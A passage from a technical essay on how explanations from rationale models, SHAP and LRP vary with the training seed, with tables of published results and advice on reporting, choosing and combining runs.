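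The penalty for leaving informative text out of the rationale does not prevent the selector from passing a signal to the predictor. The selector can keep all the evidence, which satisfies the penalty, and add the first one or two words as a signal. The predictor may then use only that signal, while the rest of the rationale makes the model look reasonable.

### Evidence from trained models

These examples show what can happen, but not what usually does. Jacovi and Goldberg tested real models by training a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The table shows that network's accuracy in percent.

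| Data | Chance | Lei et al. | Bastings et al. | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

The mask usually carries some information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses that information. Even a good selector's masks will differ between the classes if, for example, reviewers put praise at the end and complaints at the start. The FRESH results support this explanation, because its masks were also informative even though its selector gets no feedback from the predictor and so isn't trained to signal to it through the mask. The jointly trained models had more informative masks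 than FRESH on SST, AGNews, IMDB and Elec, which is consistent with some additional signalling.

To examine the selector, Zheng and colleagues trained one model of Lei and colleagues' type and one of Bastings and colleagues' type on five-class SST. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time in the test sentences with a synonym, such as "slice" for "piece". Each replacement had to be among 30 words that BERT predicted would fit the sentence, and also in a dictionary's list of synonyms. People who checked 100 replacements judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the same rationale would still be adequate in all 91.

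Zheng and colleagues counted only word replacements that left the prediction unchanged. The selection stayed the same in 77.4% of these cases for Lei and colleagues' model and 66.5% for Bastings and colleagues' model. In Bastings and colleagues' model, 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away, so whether the selector keeps a word depends a good deal on the words around it. Because replacements that changed the prediction were left out, these figures can't show how often dropped words affect the label.

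They also asked graduate students with machine learning knowledge to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. With so few answers, the true success rate could be nearly two in three, so the result is only weak evidence that people can't predict the selector at all.

#### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest having the predictor classify the full text first. A selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and a final step checks that they do. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. However, the selected words are only supporting evidence, because the predictor also saw the rest of the text when it made the decision.

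Zheng and colleagues prefer models that select a rationale before predicting, with a selector that people can understand. They object that a classifier may give arbitrary results on text with missing words if it wasn't trained on such text. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly masked texts in training.

Neither order determines which words to show. Jacovi and Goldberg expect many selections to pass the verification step, so the choice among them could still depend on the seed.

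### Ordinary classifiers have unstable explanations too

Explanations can still change with the seed if a user avoids joint training and instead trains an ordinary classifier and explains it afterwards.

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the seed. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network and gives each token a relevance score. For two short news texts, the correlation between different models' explanations was 0.15 and 0.39, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Among the 100 models with the most similar accuracy, between 95.0 and 95.7%, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.38.

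Three models trained with different seeds all classified one article correctly, but two gave high relevance to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the third emphasised nouns such as "parties" and "government".

A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, because its training has a unique solution. Its accuracy was 88.9%, at least six points below that of the 100 similar models. Its consistency is useful, but doesn't show that the features the regression relies on are the only good ones.

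#### When one word decides the class

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, by some of the same researchers, examines what makes explanations stable. They generated ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. They kept 100 models, all with perfect accuracy. The models' explanations were almost identical and gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words made the explanations slightly less stable.

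The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified perfectly, but stability in that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can only assign relevance to words that are present, and no word in those sentences was evidence for the class.

Rationale models could have the same difficulty with classes such as "not hateful". If a length target forces the selector to keep words from a harmless post, the words it keeps may depend on the seed.

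The value of 0.7 looks much better than the earlier 0.15 and 0.39, but it measures something else. It is the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean explanation of the other models. Averaging removes much of the noise. If every pair of explanations has correlation $r$, the correlation with the mean of $m$ others is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}}$$

With 99 other models, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. The earlier correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would correspond to scores of roughly 0.38 and 0.62.

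On real text, explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics than for news and opinion articles. The researchers suspect this is because the two scientific fields use more distinctive words, but the texts also differed in length and language.

#### Different reasons, seldom opposite ones

Brunet and colleagues studied explanations of credit and insurance risk. They used Shapley values, which measure how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the other features. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 networks that differed only in the seed. They also took the best 36 models from a wider search. These models differed in settings, data split and sometimes type. The researchers explained all models within a group with the same random samples, so noise in the estimates couldn't create differences between them.

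The table shows how often two models gave an applicant different explanations, in percent. "Different top three" means that the three most important features, or the direction of their effects, didn't match. "Opposite effect" means that at least one top-three feature raised the risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

| Data | Seeds only: different top three | Seeds only: opposite effect | Wider search: different top three | Wider search: opposite effect |
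|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1 | 2.3 | 79.4 | 36.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 11.1 |
| Safe Driver | 43.4 | 0.2 | 76.6 | 13.0 |

A new seed often changed which reasons ranked highest, but seldom reversed one. Reversals were somewhat more common when more features counted as top features, and with another version of the Shapley values that compares each applicant with the average one. Brunet and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, contradictions become more likely when features are strongly correlated. Words and phrases in reviews are often correlated too, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

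#### Noise from the explanation method

SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, can give different explanations for the same trained model. It fills in "missing" features with values from a sample of other people's data, and a new sample can change the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a loan applicant called Alice gets three reasons for her refusal in one run and three entirely different ones in the next.

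Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately. On the smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 people, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP. On the larger ones, with about 45,000 people, rerunning SHAP caused more. On Give Me Some Credit, two SHAP runs on one neural network disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The experiment didn't control every random choice inside SHAP, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the sample.

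Rationale models avoid this problem if they stop drawing random masks after training.

But an explanation can be consistent across runs and still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data into clusters, which greatly reduced the variation between SHAP runs. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these steadier explanations differed from a reference based on all the background data by more than the study's threshold, compared with only 6% of explanations based on random samples.

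#### Scores and selections are on different scales

None of these results shows whether jointly trained rationale models are more or less stable than ordinary classifiers. LRP and SHAP give every word or feature a score, while a selector keeps or drops each one. Suppose one run gives five words the scores 0.40, 0.39, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, and another swaps the first two scores. The correlation between the runs is above 0.99, but if each run keeps only its top word, the overlap is zero.

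Real explanations show the same effect. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between SHAP scores, practically no pair of runs exceeded the threshold for a large difference. When they compared the top three features instead, up to 49% of pairs did, depending on the dataset and model. A fair comparison with rationale models would require turning an ordinary classifier's scores into selections of the same length as the rationales and measuring their overlap.

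Instability therefore also occurs without joint training, but it can do more harm in a jointly trained rationale model, where a poor selection of words also limits what the predictor can learn. If LRP highlights poor words, the classifier's prediction stays the same.

### Fixing the form of the explanation in advance

A recent proposal is to make every run explain itself in the same terms. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fix a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "state elections", before training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, must pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible output word $y$ is then an exact sum

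$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. The model also trains on text with masked words, so measuring the effect of removing a word doesn't require an input unlike anything in training. That addresses the objection Zheng and colleagues raised to classifying incomplete text.

Different runs would share the concept library, the meaning of a missing word and the way contributions add up. This makes their explanations easier to compare, but they can still disagree. If one run reaches a score of 2.0 by adding 1.5 from one concept and 0.5 from another, a second run could reverse the two contributions and reach the same total. Madsen and colleagues say that different runs still produce different parameters.

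The fixed library also covers only part of the explanation. After the later stages of training, each prediction can draw on up to 32 concepts from the library and 128 others that the model learned without labels and that may differ between runs. A concept can carry hidden information, as when one labelled "sports" also encodes gender. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and they describe their fixed library as a first version.

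### What one run can support

How much the seed matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the rationale.

#### Auditing the deployed model

An auditor wants to know how one particular model behaves, so that model is the right one to examine, and the results of training with another seed are irrelevant.

Even so, a bad rationale is more informative than a good one. If the predictor received only a hospital's name, something is clearly wrong, but a sensible phrase doesn't rule out that the selector decided on other grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a mixed product review for which the model selects only the word "nice". A customer can't tell from that rationale whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision.

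The auditor can check by replacing each dropped word in turn and rerunning the whole model. For a 145-word beer review with a 10% rationale, that takes about 130 extra predictions. This check would miss effects that appear only when several words change together, but it would catch a case like "Iran".

The audit also applies only to the version tested. Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may not help users much without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use. Retraining a rationale model with the same data and settings can change its selections, so the new version needs a new audit.

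#### Learning about the data

If researchers instead want to know which words are related to the label in general, a single run is weak evidence. *But Are You Sure?* argues more generally that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that generated the data.

If a model from a single run is accurate on new texts, its selector and predictor can together classify those texts from short excerpts. If an independently trained predictor also does well on the excerpts, the selected words are probably informative. But a single run can't show that they are the most informative words, or that the dropped words are irrelevant. For example, if a film review contains three equally damning phrases, the selector might pick only one.

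Suppose one run selects a certain phrase, and we want to know what share of all runs would select it. If we considered every share from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing that run, there is still a one-in-four chance that most runs would leave the phrase out. A single run is more informative if the evidence occurs only once, as with "John", but a researcher who already knew the evidence occurred only once would have less need for the model.

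#### Justifying a decision to the person affected

Explanations that highlight a few features are popular partly because they appear to meet legal requirements in the United States and Europe, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). Advocates also hope explanations will help people recognise when to contest a decision.

Seed sensitivity causes the most trouble when people use a rationale to decide what to change. Suppose a website removes a post containing two insults, and the rationale shows only the first. The author deletes that insult and posts again, and the model removes the post because of the second. The original rationale was faithful, but it misled the author about what needed to change. A model trained with another seed might have highlighted only the second insult, and the author would have left the first in place.

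Still, either insult might be reason enough to remove the post under the website's rules. If so, the variation between seeds doesn't make the decision unjustified. Bogaert and colleagues similarly consider it less of a problem if a model's different explanations correspond to different plausible readings of the law. It is worse if another seed would have selected "the" and a comma. The post's author can't tell from one run which situation applies.

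A convincing rationale isn't necessarily trustworthy either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that training models to give plausible explanations is an ethical problem, because users want to understand a decision, not be persuaded that it was right. In the film review, "disappointed" is more convincing than "Iran" because it hides the objectionable reason.

Sometimes the decision depends on the seed or the choice of model. When Brunet and colleagues set their models to accept half the applicants, two equally good models disagreed on 4 to 13% of them, depending on the data and how the models were chosen. A faithful rationale can tell one of those people why this model refused them, but it can't justify using this model rather than one that would have accepted them. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) treats this problem as arbitrariness in selecting a single model.

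A model's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its explanation is stable. Brunet and colleagues found that, on two of their three datasets, agreement between models on an applicant's risk had practically no relation to agreement on the reasons for it. Hwang and colleagues also found unstable feature rankings for very confident predictions. Both results concern Shapley values and may not carry over to rationale models, but they are a reason not to assume that a confident prediction has a reliable rationale.

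Human decision-makers can be arbitrary too, as Brunet and colleagues point out, so perfect consistency may be too much to ask. They recommend at least telling users exactly what is being explained. For a rationale model, that could mean stating that the predictor received only the selected words, that other words may have influenced the selection, and that an equally accurate model might have selected different words.

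## How to train, compare and combine several runs

Someone who trains a single rationale model can't tell whether the run was typical or lucky. Training several models helps, but seeing even one failure can take more runs than one might expect. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $(1-p)^n$. When one run in five fails, that chance is 51% with three runs, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

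The same formula shows how high the failure rate $p$ could still be when all $n$ runs succeed. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the rate at which $n$ good runs in a row would happen only one time in twenty, and any lower rate remains plausible.

| Runs | Chance of no failure if one run in five fails | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | up to 63% |
| 5 | 33% | up to 45% |
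| 10 | 11% | up to 26% |
| 14 | 4% | up to 19% |
| 30 | 0.1% | up to 10% |

A method that fails almost half the time can still produce five good runs out of five. Ten or more runs are practical with small networks, since five runs of FR on HateXplain took far less time than one run of GenSPP. That many runs may take too long with BERT.

Standard deviations from a few runs are also imprecise. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which tests a method for explaining graph networks, warns that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates only the order of magnitude of the noise. (Its text gives three seeds but its table captions give five, so it is unclear which applies.) If scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 2 points is consistent with a true value from 1.0 to 12.6 with three runs, 1.2 to 5.7 with five and 1.4 to 3.7 with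 ten. Occasional failures make the distribution lopsided and increase the uncertainty.

For the same reason, claiming that one method is steadier than another requires a large difference in their standard deviations. To pass the usual 5% test, the standard deviations must differ by a factor of about three with five runs of each method, or about two with ten runs of each. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of RNP and VER, the difference on the smell ratings (10.4 and 3.1) just passes, while the difference on the look ratings (2.1 and 1.5) is well within what chance could produce.

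### What to report

Researchers should report the score of every run, or at least the full range. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* reports a rationale F1 of 43.5 ± 21.7 for RNP on the smell ratings. That result could reflect either one failed run out of five or five runs spread evenly from 16 to 71, and listing the five scores would have shown which occurred.

Reported results should include collapsed runs. Suppose five runs have a rationale F1 of 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.00. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Dropping the last run as a "training failure" changes the result to 0.60 ± 0.02, but someone using the method would still risk a collapsed run.

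Rationale length needs its own column because some tests favor long explanations. One such test counts how often a model's prediction changes when the model receives only its explanation. GAT, the graph model without a size penalty, did very well on MUTAGENICITY, where its predictions changed in only 0.37% of cases. But as Tai and colleagues point out, its explanations kept most of each graph, so they left out little that could have changed the prediction.

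Rationale F1 is useful where annotations exist, and overlap between runs helps even without them. Five runs make ten pairs and ten runs make 45, so researchers can report the average and lowest overlap across pairs, alongside the overlap expected between random selections of the same length.

What the seed changed also matters. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work trained one graph network with a fixed seed and varied only the seed of the method that explained it. Such runs all explain the same model. The paper instead trained a new network for each of its ten seeds, because it found that robustness varied substantially with the network's initial weights.

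### Choosing one run

A developer who has trained ten models still has to choose one to deploy. Picking the run with the highest validation accuracy rules out runs that classify badly, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest. MGR's runs on the planted strings, for instance, differed widely in rationale F1 at nearly equal accuracy. Selecting by accuracy can even favor a model with worse rationales. After Ruggeri and Signorelli's sabotage, MCD's label F1 on HateXplain rose slightly while its rationale F1 halved.

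Choosing by total validation loss isn't safe either. Ruggeri and Signorelli compare a solution that has a prediction loss of 0 and penalties of 1 with another that has 0.5 for both. The totals are equal, although the first model predicts perfectly from a long or scattered rationale and the second is mediocre at both jobs. They prefer to treat prediction as a requirement and minimise only the penalties:

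$$\min_{\text{selector}} \; \Omega(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\text{predictor}} \mathcal{L} \le l + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Omega(m)$ is the total of the length and contiguity penalties for mask $m$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss, $l$ is the loss of a classifier that reads the full text, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated gap. They use this to motivate GenSPP, but it would also work as a rule for choosing among finished runs. One would discard every run whose loss is more than $\varepsilon$ above that of the full-text classifier, then take the remaining run with the lowest total penalty.

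This rule's weakness is that it would choose a run that encodes labels in punctuation, because such a code predicts well at a very low penalty. A quick check is to give the words that run A selected to run B's predictor. If B predicts the correct labels, the words probably carry evidence that doesn't depend on a code specific to run A. If B fails, run A may be using a code, but B may also never have trained on those words.

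A researcher could choose among runs more directly by scoring their rationales against human-marked words. But these models are supposed to learn rationales without word labels, and picking the best of ten runs by rationale F1 uses such labels. A researcher who does this should say so, choose the run on one set of annotated texts and test it on another, and compare the result with models trained on the same annotations.

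Picking the best run also inflates the reported score. If runs have an average rationale F1 of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of five will average 55.8 and the best of ten 57.7. A method could score almost eight points higher than an identical one if its developers reported the best of ten runs and the other method's developers reported a single run.

### Recent practice

Six papers on rationale models from 2024 to 2026 give a rough idea of what researchers do now.

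| Paper | Year | Seeds | Spread in the main results | Source of competing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruggeri and Signorelli | 2024 | 5 | Yes, for all models | Trained all rivals themselves |
| Hu and Yu, G-RAT | 2024 | Single scores in the sabotage test | No | Trained RNP and FR for the sabotage test |
| *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* | 2024 | 5 | Yes | Copied RNP's BERT scores from another paper |
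| Liu and colleagues, VER | 2025 | 5 | Yes, for RNP and VER | Trained RNP with the same seeds |
| Yuan and colleagues, PLMR | 2025 | 5 in the comparison of layers | No | Copied RNP's BERT score, trained the recurrent models |
| Dai and Goebel, REKD | 2026 | 10 | Yes | Trained all models with the same seeds |

This improves on earlier work, where a paper might report the spread only for its own method. Scores copied from other papers remain a problem, because a difference between two papers' scores can come from tuning or from how the texts were shortened. The sample is too small, and too dependent on one research group, to show how common each practice is.

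Papers that average over all seeds don't have to pick a run, but they still pick settings. *LogicXGNN* (2025), which explains graph networks with logical rules, ran its whole pipeline with three seeds and reported the best results across different decision tree depths. Tai and colleagues lowered one model's penalty weight on BA-2MOTIFS from 1 to 0.05 because validation accuracy was higher. Both papers disclose the choice. For rationale models, choosing a penalty weight by validation accuracy may simply select the setting that keeps the most text.

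### Combining masks

A user could combine the selections of several runs instead of choosing one run. For example, say three runs are each allowed to keep two words of the ten-word negative review "Sadly not a good film, and hardly a funny one".

| Mask | Words kept | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | not, good | 2 |
| Run 2 | sadly, good | 2 |
| Run 3 | hardly, funny | 2 |
| Intersection | none | 0 |
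| Majority vote | good | 1 |
| Union | sadly, not, good, hardly, funny | 5 |

Each run found a reasonable sign that the review is negative. No word appears in all three masks, so the intersection is empty. The majority vote is worse because it keeps only "good", which on its own suggests a positive review. The union contains all the evidence but is two and a half times the length limit.

Adding a second word to the majority vote doesn't solve the problem. The other four words have one vote each, so the choice between "not good" and "good funny" is again arbitrary.

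Combined masks work much better when the evidence occurs only once. If every run keeps the phrase containing the evidence but adds different filler, both the intersection and the majority vote remove the filler. The size of a combined mask also indicates how much the runs agree. If five runs each kept a random 10% of a 145-word review, their union would contain about 59 words and their majority vote about one.

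#### Whose explanation is it?

None of the three predictors in the example received only the word "good", so the majority vote doesn't explain any of their predictions. InterpretDL, a software library that can average explanations over several models, describes the result as "more like an explanation for the data" than for specific models. That may suit a researcher studying film reviews, but an auditor needs an explanation of a specific model.

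The union is a partial exception. If the three models vote on the label, the union contains exactly the words that their predictors received between them. But it doesn't show which words were in the same rationale, so presenting the three rationales side by side would be more informative and only one word longer.

Training a new predictor on the combined masks restores the guarantee that the predictor received only the words shown. FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, relies on the same step and accepts selections from any source. A user would combine the masks for all training texts, train the predictor on them, and apply the same combination rule to new texts. Every selector would have to run on each new text, unless the user also trained one new selector to imitate the combined mask, which FRESH allows and which would be a form of distillation, like REKD.

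Retraining can't recover evidence that the combination removed. A new predictor trained on "good" in this negative review and in many positive ones will learn that the word is a weak clue, and will be less accurate as a result. The selectors also still take the whole text as input, so the retrained model has the same faithfulness gap as any other rationale model.

#### Refitting after a change of mask

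Experiments on graph networks show how much the retraining step can matter. To correct the explanations of trained models, Tai and colleagues lowered the edge scores that changed on a second pass. They then froze everything except the final classifier and trained it for ten more epochs on the corrected explanations. The table shows accuracy over ten seeds for SMGNN, the model with a size penalty.

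| Data and encoder | Original | Corrected scores | Corrected scores, refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2MOTIFS, GIN | 95.50 ± 12.52 | 95.50 ± 13.50 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| BENZENE, GraphSAGE | 86.88 ± 8.80 | 86.49 ± 9.24 | 91.54 ± 1.52 |
| BENZENE, GatedGCN | 82.66 ± 9.47 | 81.81 ± 10.19 | 90.89 ± 1.97 |

Correcting the scores barely changed accuracy, but refitting the classifier removed most of the spread between seeds. The weak runs had apparently produced usable explanations that their classifiers handled badly. A likely reason is that these models train on randomly sampled edges but use fractional scores at test time, so the original classifier received input unlike its training data even before the correction.

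Tai and colleagues recommend this refit before using validation accuracy to compare versions of an explanation. It would also make sense before comparing runs of a text model or ways of combining their masks. Otherwise, a good selection may score lower than a worse one because its predictor hasn't adapted to it.

### The explanation ensemble for graph networks

The ensemble proposed by Tai and colleagues in 2025 requires several models of the same type, each trained from a different seed. It combines the models' edge scores into one explanation and treats disagreement between the scores for an edge as a sign that the edge is unreliable.

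A simple way to combine edge scores is to average them across models. An edge that scores 0.9 in all five models would keep its 0.9, while an edge that scores 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other four would drop to 0.26. This is easier than combining text masks because the scores are fractional, so the combined explanation doesn't have to keep or drop each edge outright.

In their 2026 experiments, Tai and colleagues built ensembles of five from ten trained models of each type. With the GraphSAGE encoder on BA-2MOTIFS, single SMGNN models had an accuracy of 95.70 ± 10.92, and the ensembles reached 99.41 ± 0.49. The ±0.49 probably understates how much the ensembles vary, because ten models yield only two ensembles of five with no members in common, and any larger set of ensembles must share some models.

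Using five models instead of one takes about 400% more computation, while the second-pass correction needs only one model and adds 4 to 6%. Releasing trained models reduces the computation others need. For example, the 2026 paper reused the models from the 2025 paper to test a new correction on ten seeds per type without retraining.

### Using disagreement as a warning

A user can also keep the runs separate, calculate the average rationale overlap across all pairs of runs for each text, and flag the texts where it is low. A model's confidence can't replace this check, because Brunet and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues found unstable explanations even where predictions were stable or confident.

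A flagged text has no single stable rationale, but its rationales may still be good. In the film review above, the three overlaps are 1/3, 0 and 0, which average 0.11. This is lower than the 0.14 expected if each run had picked two of the ten words at random. Even so, each run picked out a fair reason for the negative label.

When runs select different words from the same text, testing each run's predictor on the other runs' words can help explain why. If the predictors still give the right label, the text probably repeats its evidence, and the user can show several of the phrases. If they fail, it would be safer to show no rationale, or to show one with a note that other runs chose differently. Predictors may often fail this way on harmless posts in a hate speech dataset.

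High overlap between runs is less reassuring than it looks. Even when all five runs select a phrase, up to 45% of further runs could plausibly leave it out, by the same calculation as for failures. The runs may also share a mistake, such as selecting praise for a beer's smell when the rating is for its look. Tai and colleagues acknowledge this limit for graphs, where comparing models exposes only some of the noise in an explanation and misses any unneeded edge that scores high in every model.
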